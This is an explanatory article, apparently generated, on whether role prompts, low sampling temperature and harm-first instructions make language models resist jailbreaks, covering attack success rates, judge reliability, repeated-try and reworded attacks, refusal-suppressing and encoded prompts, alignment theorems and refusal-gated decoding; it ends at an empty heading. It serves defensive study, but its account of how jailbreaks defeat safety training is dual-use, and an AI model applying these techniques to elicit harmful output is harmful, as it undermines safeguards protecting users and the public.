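# Role prompts, low temperature and harm-first instructions as defences against jailbreaks

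## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A large language model writes text by predicting one small piece at a time, and the companies that make these models train them to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input designed to get past that refusal. Developers who build products on another company's model often cannot retrain it, so they try to make it safer by changing the text they put before the conversation and the settings that control how the model selects each piece of text.

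For example, a developer might build a customer-service agent for an electronics shop. The developer tells the model that it is a support assistant and may discuss only orders, returns and repairs. The developer also sets the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to zero, and adds an instruction to check every request for possible harm before helping. A visitor to the shop's website then tries to get the agent to explain how to build a weapon.

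The setup contains three separate claims: that a narrow role, a low temperature and an instruction to think of harm first each make harmful answers rarer when someone is trying to elicit them. To test the role, a researcher would run the same attacks on the same model with and without it, and ideally with an irrelevant prompt of similar length, since any text before a conversation can change what a model produces. To test temperature, the researcher would hold the prompt fixed, vary the setting, draw many answers to each request and check whether harmful answers became rarer at lower settings. The harm instruction also needs a with-and-without comparison, plus a batch of harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. A good score for the finished agent would not show whether any one of the three helped, since the developer turned them all on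 together.

### What each measure changes

The system prompt is the text a developer places before the conversation to set the model's role and rules. The part that tells the model who it is ("you are a support assistant") is called a role prompt, or persona prompt. A role prompt may use a role archetype, which is a stock figure with familiar traits, such as a tutor, an engineer or an auditor. If it also limits what the model may discuss or do, as the shop's does, it sets up a constrained persona.

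A chat window may show the system prompt and the user's messages separately, but software joins them into a single prompt before the model processes them, as *Messages and Special Tokens* explains. It is part of a course from Hugging Face, a company that hosts many openly available models. The prompt is a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* gives an example in which the system message tells a chatbot to talk like a pirate and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The software writes both messages as one sequence, with special markers showing where each starts and whose it is. The model continues the sequence by answering, in pirate dialect, that helicopters are not food.

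So the shop's rules and the attacker's words arrive as tokens in the same context. The markers are supposed to show which text takes priority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the intended order: system text outranks the user's messages, and the model should treat material that an agent fetches from outside, such as a web page, as information rather than instructions. But a model has to learn that order, and the format doesn't enforce it. The paper cites earlier studies in which moving instructions from one role to another often left the output unchanged.

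Temperature acts later, when the model produces its answer. The model computes a probability for every candidate for the next token, and software then draws one, a step called sampling. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, while a low one concentrates them on the most likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of randomness in jailbreak testing, gives an illustration in which the same attack succeeds 10% of the time at temperature 0 and 40% at temperature 1. It also found that some models vary their output even under greedy decoding, so temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers.

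The temperature setting has no effect on some current models. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still accept requests that include a temperature but no longer apply it. A developer who moved the shop's agent to either model could keep relying on a low temperature as a safeguard without knowing that the setting was no longer applied.

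Safety training changes the weights, the learned numbers from which the model computes its probabilities, so that it refuses harmful requests or follows stated principles. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, name the usual two components: instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests and good responses, and preference optimisation, in which training makes preferred responses more likely than rejected ones. The new weights are in use for every token, whatever the prompt contains. A system prompt has its effect only through those weights, and a model that had never learned to follow system instructions would give a developer little to work with. Most comparisons of prompting with training are therefore really comparisons of a trained model with and without extra text on top. (Researchers have a further option, steering, which alters the model's internal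 activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while running, and leaves the prompt as it was.)

"Harm-first prompting" has no settled technical meaning. Here it means any instruction to assess possible harm, or to rank avoiding it above helpfulness, before answering. The instruction can be a single sentence asking for care or an elaborate procedure in which the model must first write out the likely consequences, and a result for one might not hold for the other. The nearest established category is probably "safety-oriented system prompting", the heading that *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses for earlier work on system prompts as safety measures.

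### Four outcomes that look alike

Jailbreak resistance means refusing a harmful request when it comes as part of an attack. Much of the confidence in role prompts, low temperature and harm-first instructions comes instead from evidence that a model stays in its role, gives consistent answers or refuses harmful requests made openly.

Staying in role is the easiest to mistake for safety, because a strict role prompt does produce it. *Prompt Volatility* (2026), by the independent researcher de Souza Melo, compared a strict role prompt for a technical analyst with a loose one on a GPT-4-class model. Each version was tested with an attempt to redefine its role, irrelevant text and an instruction that contradicted its rules. Over seven runs, the strict version scored 2.0 out of 2 for "identity stability" every time, while the loose version averaged 1.43. The score came from checking for words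 and constraints that fit the role, and de Souza Melo attributes the lack of variation to the metric reaching its ceiling. The score did not measure whether an answer was harmful. The shop's agent could explain how to disable a stolen phone's lock and still score full marks for identity stability if it answered in the voice of a repair adviser.

A model can answer consistently and still be unsafe. If the most probable answer to an attack is harmful, greedy decoding will tend to produce it every time.

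Refusing open requests is more relevant, but it differs measurably from refusing under attack. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent 264 harmful requests to eight models with publicly available weights, first as written and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% on average. For the three models of 31 billion parameters or fewer, the rise was about 21 percentage points, while three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack, possibly because they recognised the style of a jailbreak and refused on that basis. The 11.08% is not an ordinary failure rate, because Maple and colleagues kept only requests that at least two of twelve models had answered unsafely in a screening round. Park and colleagues report a starker contrast, with no successes on open requests but success rates from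 2% to 58% for one model under one fixed attack when only the role prompt changed.

### What an attack success rate counts

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge finds that the attack obtained a harmful answer. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model, and the choice of judge can affect the measured rate more than the attack does. Maple and colleagues point out that success has no standard definition. Some studies count any answer that does not refuse, others require a substantive attempt to respond, and others count only an answer that fulfils the harmful purpose.

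Xie and colleagues classified answers by whether they supplied the harmful content, not by how they opened. An answer that begins with an apology or an ethical warning but then supplies the content counts as fulfilment, and one that begins with "Sure" but supplies nothing useful counts as refusal. They collected more than 7,000 human judgements to check automated judges against, and found that small models fine-tuned on such judgements could agree with people more than 80% of the time. Such models are useful for running thousands of tests, but their errors could affect the result when two prompts differ by only a few percentage points.

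Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three small open models and found that an attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on the judge. One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded in 96.0% of cases when the judge was a list of refusal phrases and in 2.7% when a language model scored how specific and convincing the answer was. When the researchers read one model's final answers, 31 of 50 had only translated the request back into English, neither refusing it nor helping with it. For another attack, built on nested fiction, the language-model judge found successes in 37.3% of cases and a fine-tuned classifier found none, so the language-model judge is not always the stricter one.

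A low success rate can also come with over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a customer who asks the shop's agent how to kill a frozen program on a laptop should get an answer. Maple and colleagues warn that developers can train a system to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, including benign prompts. They want safety scores read alongside capability scores because "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". If a test of a harm-first prompt reports results only for harmful requests, readers can't tell whether the prompt causes over-refusal.

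What the attacker may do also matters. A static attack uses a prompt written beforehand that does not change in response to the defence. The MLCommons attacks are of this kind, each a single message with no follow-up. An adaptive attack changes in response to the defence or the model's replies. For example, an attacker who has worked out that the shop's agent discusses only repairs can present the next request as a repair question, which no prompt written in advance for a general chatbot would do. Ye and colleagues cite work in which human testers reached success rates near 100% against models with near-perfect scores on safety benchmarks. Static tests are still worth running because they can show that a defence is inadequate, but passing them is little evidence that it would stop an adaptive attack.

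The simplest method is to repeat the request. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, ninety tries bring it to about 60%. Real tries need not be independent, and requests differ in difficulty, but Nguyen and colleagues found that repetition also increased success in practice. They put 50 plain harmful requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, with no jailbreak, at a temperature of 0.8. One answer per request gave no successes under any of their judges. A hundred answers per request gave at least one success for 50% of the requests according to the language-model judge, and for roughly 42% on an informal reading by hand. One refusal per request is therefore weak evidence of safety. They did not repeat the experiment at a lower temperature, so it does not show how much of the rise a lower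 setting would have prevented.

### Why fifty requests are few

Many of these experiments use about 50 requests per condition, so their percentages are less precise than they look. The usual 95% error bar for a proportion p̂ from n trials is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). It relies on the central limit theorem, which describes large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions and found these bars too narrow. Even at 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If none of 50 requests succeeds, the formula gives an error bar of zero width, which wrongly implies that the attack never works.

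Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older method that behaves well with few trials. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also settles on Wilson for small pass-or-fail tests, after comparing methods on synthetic and real data. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

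For 1 success in 50, or 2%, this method gives an interval of about 0.4% to 10.5%, where the familiar formula would give one that starts below zero. For 29 in 50, or 58%, it gives about 44% to 71%. These two rates are the ends of the range that Park and colleagues reported, and their intervals are so far apart that the chance selection of test requests is unlikely to explain the difference. Most reported differences are smaller. If a prompt raised an attack's successes from 1 in 50 to 4 in 50, the rate would quadruple, but the interval for 4 in 50, about 3% to 19%, would still overlap heavily with the interval for 1 in 50. Even if a defence blocks all 50 attempts, the true success rate of the attack could still be about 7%.

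The interval accounts only for chance in the sample of requests. It assumes that the judge labelled every answer correctly, and it applies only to the attack, temperature and number of tries that the researchers used.

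## What probability theory predicts

According to the formula for sampling, an attack success rate measured at one temperature may rise or fall at another, depending on how likely the model already was to comply.

For every candidate token the model computes a score, called a logit. The software divides each logit z by the temperature T and converts the results into probabilities with a function called the softmax:

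pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1, the sampling probabilities are the model's own. Any other temperature raises each of these to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, because exp(z/T) equals exp(z) raised to the power 1/T. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) also write the rule as a power of the model's probabilities.

Suppose that the model makes a single choice, to comply with a harmful request or to refuse it, and that it complies with probability p at T = 1. At temperature T that probability becomes

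p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

A temperature of 0.2 therefore raises the odds of compliance to the fifth power. If the shop's agent would comply with a request with probability 0.30, the odds are 3 to 7, or 0.43. The fifth power of that is about 0.014, so the probability of compliance also falls to about 0.014. If an attacker rewrites the request and raises the initial probability to 0.55, the odds are 11 to 9, or 1.22. Their fifth power is 2.73, so the probability rises to about 0.73.

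| Temperature | Compliance, original request | Compliance, request inside an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.014 | 0.73 |
| 0 (greedy) | 0 | 1 |

A lower temperature moves the probability that an attack succeeds further from one half. A model that usually refuses will lapse less often, but an attack that already succeeds more than half the time will succeed more often.

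An average can hide these opposite effects. If half the requests have a compliance probability of 0.30 and half have 0.55, the average success rate is 42.5% at T = 1 and about 37% at T = 0.2. A researcher who looked only at the average would report a small benefit from the lower temperature, although it had almost eliminated successes on the first half of the requests and increased them by a third on the second.

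### From one choice to many tokens

A real answer takes hundreds of choices, and the software applies the temperature to each one separately, so treating the answer as a single choice is a simplification. Suppose a model has three possible openings for a refusal, each with probability 0.20, and one for a compliant answer, with probability 0.40. It refuses 60% of the time at T = 1, so the two-outcome formula predicts that T = 0.2 will cut compliance to about 12%. Compliance instead rises to 91%, because the compliant opening is the most probable single token. If refusals had the single opening and compliant answers had several, a low temperature would protect the model better than the formula predicts. This case may be more common, since trained refusals often start with stock phrases.

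Karan and Du prove a general version of this, showing that lowering the temperature token by token differs from making the most probable whole answers more probable. In their example, one first token leads to a single whole answer with probability 0.40, and another leads to two whole answers with probability 0.25 each. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers favours the first token, by 0.160 to 0.125. Squaring the token probabilities, which is what a temperature of 0.5 does, favours the second, by 0.250 to 0.160. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) also notes that low-temperature sampling has no mechanism to account for how a token affects the likelihood of what follows. A low temperature therefore sharpens the choice of an opening regardless of whether a harmful answer is likely to follow.

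### Repeated tries and reworded ones

If an attacker repeats a request N times, the chance that at least one independent try succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At p = 0.014, the attacker needs about fifty tries for an even chance of success. At T = 1, where p was 0.30, two tries would be enough. The lower temperature therefore multiplies the number of tries needed by about 25, and at T = 0.1 the attacker would need more than 3,000. This is a real benefit if the developer also limits how often one visitor can ask.

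At temperature 0, repeating the same request gains an attacker almost nothing because the answer hardly varies. But rewording the request changes the model's probabilities, and some wordings may push the probability of compliance above one half. If 2% of the wordings an attacker can generate do so, fifty chosen at random give a 64% chance of at least one success, even at temperature 0. Temperature doesn't control this randomness, which comes from the attacker's choice of words.

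Both calculations assume that every request has the same p, which makes repetition look more effective than it is. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports tests of an attack that sends many randomly altered copies of a request to a Llama model. With no defence, 11.3% of single tries succeeded, and 89% of requests succeeded at least once in a hundred tries. If every request had a p of 11.3%, practically all of them would have succeeded. With one of the tested defences, the rates were 3.7% and 67%, whereas the formula predicts 98% for a hundred tries. Some requests succeeded on nearly every try, while many others never succeeded in a hundred.

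Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, build this variation into the formula. If P is the probability that one answer to a given request is safe, the chance that k answers are all safe is P^k, and the share of requests that survive k tries is the average of P^k over all requests. How fast this share shrinks depends on the safest requests. If some have a P very close to 1, the share shrinks slowly, as a power of k. If an attack lowers P below some ceiling p̂ < 1 for every request, the share shrinks exponentially, roughly as p̂^k.

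In Halder and colleagues' experiments, a small Llama model showed the first pattern without an attack and the second with one. The attack, an optimised string of tokens added to the request, lowered the ceiling from 1 to about 0.9. At that ceiling, even the safest request has only a 0.5% chance of producing no harmful answer in fifty tries. A stronger proprietary model kept the slower, power-law pattern under attack. Halder and colleagues did not test added defences, so they did not directly measure how a role prompt or harm-first instruction would affect the ceiling. Still, the distinction between the patterns suggests that a prompt that lowers the attack's success rate on the first try, but leaves every request with an appreciable chance of a harmful answer, would give little protection against an attacker who can keep asking.

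The scaling law is disputed. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), which models new wordings separately from repeated answers to one wording, finds no fixed power law. It attributes the apparent shift towards exponential growth to the finite number of requests in the test set, because the hardest few determine the curve once only they remain. Both studies used language models as judges, and a judge's error rate that is negligible for one answer may matter when a single positive among a hundred answers counts as a success.

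### Prompts as evidence

Temperature and repetition work with the probabilities the prompt produces, but a role prompt or a harm-first instruction changes those probabilities. This change can be understood as conditioning, which in probability theory means revising probabilities in light of evidence.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this idea for AI assistants. All three work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. In their account, a model first learns from a vast body of text to simulate many characters, real and fictional. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the product behaves. Even before that training, developers can get a rudimentary assistant by showing the model a dialogue in which an assistant gives helpful answers, because the most probable continuation is another helpful answer. A role prompt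 works similarly on a smaller scale. The words "you are a support assistant" make text typical of support staff more probable, and an attacker's words can make a different character more probable.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) put the idea into mathematics in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture of an ill-behaved component P₋, with weight α, and a well-behaved component P₊, with weight 1 − α. After the model has processed some text s, the odds of the ill-behaved component are

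α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

Suppose that the ill-behaved component starts with a weight of 1 in 100, or odds of 1 to 99. The shop's role prompt is ten times as probable under the well-behaved component, which changes the odds to 1 to 990. The attacker then adds text that is a thousand times as probable under the ill-behaved component. The odds become 1,000 to 990, and the ill-behaved component has slightly more than half the weight. Without the role prompt, the same attack would have given it 91%. The role prompt helped, but the attacker can cancel its effect with text that favours the other component by a further factor of ten. (The example assumes that the role prompt doesn't alter how strongly the attack text counts.)

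Nothing in this calculation gives the developer's text precedence over the attacker's, which the model has to learn separately.

Some outside evidence supports the claim that characters come from the first stage of training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that, in one model with 7 billion parameters, internal patterns associated with four personas appeared early and remained stable. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that models encode emotion equally well before and after they learn to follow instructions. Neither result shows how well a role prompt can keep a model in character against an attacker.

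Marks and colleagues judge that the evidence doesn't support the stronger view that training itself is just more conditioning. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document on producing a biological weapon, with no dialogue or Assistant in it, the model changed the subject every time. Other researchers have found internal features that exist only after the later training, many of them related to refusal. Training can therefore produce refusals that persist when the text no longer suggests a careful assistant.

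Another difficulty comes from attacks that use meaningless strings of text, which are hard to interpret as evidence that the Assistant is the kind of character who helps with crimes. Marks and colleagues suggest that these strings exploit something like a bug in the model, causing it to portray the Assistant badly, though they are unsure how complete this account is. If they are right, choosing a more cautious character would do little against these attacks.

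### A theorem about protective prompts

Wolf and colleagues use the mixture to prove that an attacker can bring out any behaviour that training has made rare but not removed, given certain assumptions. They score each sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. The ill-behaved component must have an average score no higher than some negative number γ, whatever text comes before it. It must also remain distinguishable from the well-behaved component, by an average of at least β for each new sentence. (The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected logarithm of the ratio between the two components' probabilities.) Under these conditions there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

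(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The prompt in the proof consists of sentences typical of the ill-behaved component, each of which multiplies that component's odds by roughly e^β or more. The required prompt length grows only with log(1/α), so rarity gives little protection. Wolf and colleagues estimate from experiments on Llama models that log(1/α) is 18 to 30 and β is 5 to 20. With log(1/α) = 18, the ill-behaved component has an initial weight of about 1 in 66 million, but the formula gives a prompt of between four and five sentences when β = 5 and ε = 0.1.

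A second theorem covers protective prompts, called aligning prompts in the paper. It makes further assumptions about how similar the two components are and treats the protective prompt as text typical of the well-behaved component. The attack length that guarantees success then grows in proportion to the length of the protective prompt, plus smaller terms. In one experiment the estimated ratio was 1.5, so a ten-sentence system prompt would add about 15 sentences to the attack length that guarantees success, and a few more from the smaller terms.

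Wolf and colleagues' theorem gives an attack length that is enough to succeed against a protective prompt, but their appendix says that shorter attacks may exist. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the attack "must be linear in the length" of the prompt, as they claim when introducing it. A developer can't use it to calculate how much safety each extra sentence of a system prompt adds. In their test on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, a default protective prompt delayed the change in behaviour by about one sentence.

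The framework gives more reason to expect harm-first prompting to help. In a conversation, the model's own refusals become part of the text and count as evidence for the well-behaved component, so the attacker must supply more text to overcome them. If a harm-first instruction makes the model write a sound assessment before answering, that assessment should count in the same way. An assessment that wrongly finds the request harmless would help the attacker. There is less reason to expect low temperatures to help, since Wolf and colleagues note that their attacks also work under greedy decoding, because the whole distribution has moved to the ill-behaved component by the time the model answers.

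How much this proves about real models depends on whether the assumptions hold. Splitting a distribution into two components is always mathematically possible, but the ill-behaved one might not stay bad after every text, and the difference between the two might fade as the conversation gets longer. The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so training never strictly rules out a harmful sentence, but the theorem also requires a consistently ill-behaved component that text can strengthen.

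An attacker also has no direct access to that component. In their experiments, Wolf and colleagues successfully worked around this by training a second model to behave badly and sampling the attack from it. But they tested traits such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, and their score covers only the next sentence. A long, accurate set of harmful instructions is harder to obtain than one unpleasant remark. The theorem also concerns a model with fixed weights and doesn't cover a separate filter that blocks the answer before the user receives it.

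### Why trained refusals fail

The mixture model does not explain why safety training fails on some kinds of text and not others. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two causes. Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict. Mismatched generalisation arises because the text that teaches a model its general abilities is far more varied than the text that teaches it to refuse, so the model can understand some requests that it never learned to refuse.

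One test of the first cause used an attack that asks the model to start its answer with words of agreement. GPT-4 complied with 7 of 32 harmful requests, compared with 2 when the required opening was a neutral greeting. That gap is small for 32 requests, but a related attack showed a clearer one. Instructions that ruled out the usual ways of refusing succeeded 8 times, and the same instructions reversed never did. An agreeable opening works because a refusal rarely follows one in ordinary text. A low temperature can make this worse by strengthening the model's tendency to continue as the answer began.

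The second cause appeared in tests with requests written in a text encoding. GPT-4 could read the encoding and gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests, while the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them and gave harmful answers to 3%. These models are now more than three years old and the percentages are of historical interest, but the comparison shows how a model can gain an ability that its safety training does not cover.

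Of the three measures, a harm-first instruction is the most direct response to competing objectives, because it tells the model which aim takes priority. But it relies on instruction-following, which the attacker is also using. A role prompt could help or hurt. "You may discuss only repairs" gives the model another reason to refuse a question about weapons, while "you are an expert who always solves the customer's problem" adds to the pressure to comply. Lowering the temperature doesn't change the relative strength of the aims, but it makes the model follow the stronger one more often. This is consistent with Wei and colleagues' report that their best attacks worked at temperatures of both 0 and 1.

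Mismatched generalisation needs a different defence, because the model has to recognise the harm before it can prioritise it. A harm-first procedure might help if it makes the model restate an encoded request in plain language, where its trained refusals are more likely to apply. A narrow role might help even if the model doesn't recognise the harm, because the shop's agent has no reason to answer encoded messages. That protection disappears when the attacker disguises the request as a repair question. Temperature doesn't affect whether the model recognises the disguise.

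### The limits that training shares

These arguments also apply to safety training. Every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried on Claude v1.3 failed, and they think Anthropic had trained the model to refuse harmful role play. It even refused a harmless request presented in the same way. Yet for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of the other attacks succeeded.

They argue that making models larger will not solve this. The usual training method penalises the model for moving too far from what it first learned, so the conflict between safety and plausible continuation is part of the objective. They suggest bringing human values into the first stage of training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) takes this approach, arguing that an assistant built later from fragments of existing characters may inherit values its developers never intended.

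In Wolf and colleagues' formula, training and protective prompts both lengthen the attack needed to guarantee success. Training reduces α, but it may also make the bad behaviour easier to single out, which would raise β. They estimated β to be five times as large in a trained chat model as in the same model before training. If training cut α from one in a hundred to one in a million, log(1/α) would triple, but a fivefold increase in β would more than cancel that gain. They leave this as a conjecture, and their estimates came from stand-ins for the model's components, because nobody can extract the components themselves from a real model.

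*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) derives a limit in a different way. It assumes that the model's behaviour is an analytic function of its input, meaning one so smooth that its values in any small region determine its values everywhere connected to that region. If the ideal behaviours on harmful and benign inputs come from two different analytic functions, no single set of weights can match both exactly. But a developer only needs to make the errors too small or too rare for an attacker to exploit, and the proof does not rule that out.

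## Experiments that vary the temperature

Lowering the temperature makes a model's refusals more consistent, but its effect on jailbreaks varies. In some tests a temperature of 0 sharply cut an attack's success rate, and in others it made almost no difference.

### Consistency on open requests

Most of the evidence for a low temperature comes from harmful requests made without a jailbreak. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested 876 of them on four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. Each model answered each request five times at each temperature, with a different random seed each time. (The seed sets the software's random draws, so a new seed normally gives a new answer.) A language model labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. A request counted as a flip at a given temperature if its five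 answers did not all have the same label.

| Share of requests that flipped | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 7.8% |
| T = 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 13.9% |
| T = 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 16.8% |
| T = 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 19.4% |

More than half of the average increase came between temperatures 0 and 0.3, so a developer who chooses 0.3 because it seems cautious loses much of the consistency of greedy decoding.

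This consistency is useful when testing a model. For Llama, a single answer agreed with the majority of five answers for 98.7% of requests at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. A tester who asks each question only once will get a more repeatable result at temperature 0, but that result describes the product only if the product also runs at temperature 0.

The flip rate doesn't measure safety, because a model that complied with every request would never flip. In Larsen's data, full compliance was lowest, at 3.0%, at temperature 1, where the answers were least consistent. Larsen warns that this may be because answers at that setting were less coherent and failed to engage with the request. The most consistent model also wasn't the one that refused most. Gemma was the most consistent of the four over all twenty answers per request, but it refused least often, at 78.5%. Qwen 3 had the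 highest overall flip rate and refused 92.5% of the time.

More than half of the requests that flipped only moved between refusal and partial help. Over all twenty answers, an average of 24.9% of requests flipped, but this fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial help as refusal. Inconsistency also varied by subject. Llama was inconsistent on 89.3% of the 112 requests that appeared to concern copyright, 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. With copyright requests, it may be unclear whether answering does any harm.

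Of the 3,504 pairs of model and request, 454 produced full compliance at least once in twenty answers. For these pairs, the median number of tries Larsen expected an attacker to need was two. That implies a compliance rate of about one half, at which the two-outcome formula predicts that temperature has no effect. The estimate combines answers from all four temperatures, so it can't show how many of these requests greedy decoding would have refused. But it suggests that for many of them, compliance was not a rare lapse of the kind a low temperature suppresses.

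### Why answers vary at temperature 0

Between 5% and 12% of requests flipped at temperature 0, depending on the model, even though greedy decoding involves no random draws and changing the seed should have no effect. Larsen found that Llama produced identical text in all five runs for 73.4% of requests, compared with 17.6% for Qwen 2.5.

The likely cause is rounding. A graphics processor adds up long lists of numbers with limited precision, and the order in which it adds them can depend on what other requests it is handling at the same time. A different order can change the last digits of the result. If two candidate tokens are almost tied, this can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

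Some of the flips came from the judge instead. It ran at its default temperature of 1 and sometimes labelled identical texts differently. This happened for 1 of the 643 requests on which Llama's five answers matched exactly, and for 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5. At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0 were therefore measurement errors. The true number is probably higher, since the check works only when all five answers are identical.

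### Keeping refusals at a high temperature

Developers sometimes want a high temperature, for example to get more varied stories. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, propose a way to do this without losing the refusals that the model would give under greedy decoding. It works in four steps:

1. The software processes the prompt once and stores the intermediate results, so that it doesn't have to repeat the work.
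2. It starts a greedy answer and checks after each token whether the text could still be a refusal. It does this by comparing the text with a list of known refusal openings. A first word of "I" passes, because it could become "I cannot".
3. If the text stops matching every opening on the list, the software discards it and samples a new answer from the original prompt at the high temperature.
4. If the text still matches after three tokens, greedy decoding continues. An answer that matches until it ends, or until it reaches the length limit of 128 tokens, goes to the user as a refusal.

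The software keeps nothing from the discarded attempt, so any answer it then samples has the same probabilities as in ordinary high-temperature sampling. The list combines common refusal phrases with 2 to 20 openings learned separately for each model.

Howard and colleagues tested the method on seven open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They used 2,650 prompts, about half of which the models ought to refuse, and drew ten answers to each at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2. At temperature 2, ordinary sampling preserved 91.9% of the refusals that greedy decoding gave, and the new method preserved 98.3%. The difference was greater over repeated tries. Of the prompts refused under greedy decoding, between 14.5% and 38.2% got at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal with ordinary sampling, compared with 1.5% to 11.9% with the new method.

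The check added between 2.2% and 4.3% to the median response time for prompts that the model did not refuse. Writing a full greedy answer first would have nearly doubled that time. A variant that predicts refusals from the model's internal activations, which often lets it skip the check, reduced the extra time to 0.5% or less.

Another option is to have a classifier screen the prompts and send the suspicious ones to greedy decoding. Two of the classifiers that Howard and colleagues tried preserved about as many refusals as their own method. But they also flagged many prompts that the model would have answered anyway, up to 77% of them in one test set. Answers to those prompts would have lost the variety that the high temperature was meant to provide.

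The method works because refusals begin in similar ways. On one set of harmful prompts, 87 of Qwen 2.5's 91 greedy refusals opened with the same few words. In such a case, a low temperature protects a model better than the two-outcome formula predicts. At temperature 2, 43% of the samples departed from the greedy opening within four tokens, although about half of those still used other refusal wording.

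A temperature of 2 is unusually high, and the models lost far fewer refusals at temperature 1. Across the three test sets, Llama 3.1 still refused 98.5% to 99.7% of the prompts it had refused under greedy decoding, and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 still refused 94.5% to 97.1%. But ten tries at temperature 1 produced at least one coherent non-refusal for 3.2% to 17.2% of the prompts refused under greedy decoding, depending on the model. This is an argument for temperature 0 when users can keep asking.

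These figures make greedy decoding look better than it is, however. They cover only prompts that greedy decoding refused, so greedy decoding scores 100% by definition. If it answers a harmful prompt that sampling would sometimes refuse, that prompt isn't counted. A fairer comparison asks how often the model did what the test set's labels required, refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. Howard and colleagues report this for Llama 3.1:

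| Correct behaviour, Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary, T = 1 | Refusal-gated, T = 1 | Ordinary, T = 2 | Refusal-gated, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 90.35% | 90.50% | 87.20% | 89.35% |
| XSTest | 93.71% | 93.67% | 89.73% | 90.87% |
| WildJailbreak | 83.78% | 83.80% | 82.44% | 83.80% |

At temperature 1, restoring the greedy refusals made practically no difference to the scores. At temperature 2, it improved them by one to two points, though some of that gain may have come from avoiding nonsense, which counted as a failure. So greedy refusals prevented some harmful answers in this model, but at temperature 1 either there were few harmful answers to prevent or a similar number of unnecessary refusals offset the benefit.

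A lost refusal also doesn't always cause harm, because some of the refused prompts were harmless. Howard and colleagues separately looked at prompts that a model answered harmlessly under greedy decoding. At temperature 2, only 0.7% to 1.4% of the sampled answers to these prompts were harmful.

Models can produce nonsense at high temperatures, which complicates any test there. Almost every answer from Llama 3.1 at temperature 2 with standard settings was degenerate text, and Howard and colleagues had to use a different rule for excluding improbable tokens before they could test it. A judge that checks for refusal phrases would count such text as a successful attack, while one that checks for useful harmful content would count it as safe. Researchers using different judges could therefore report opposite effects of temperature from the same answers.

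All the prompts in this experiment were plain requests without jailbreaks. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that their method adds no protection when a harmful prompt already gets past greedy decoding. Greedy decoding is equivalent to temperature 0, so the method would not help against an attack that already succeeds at that temperature.

### Tests under attack

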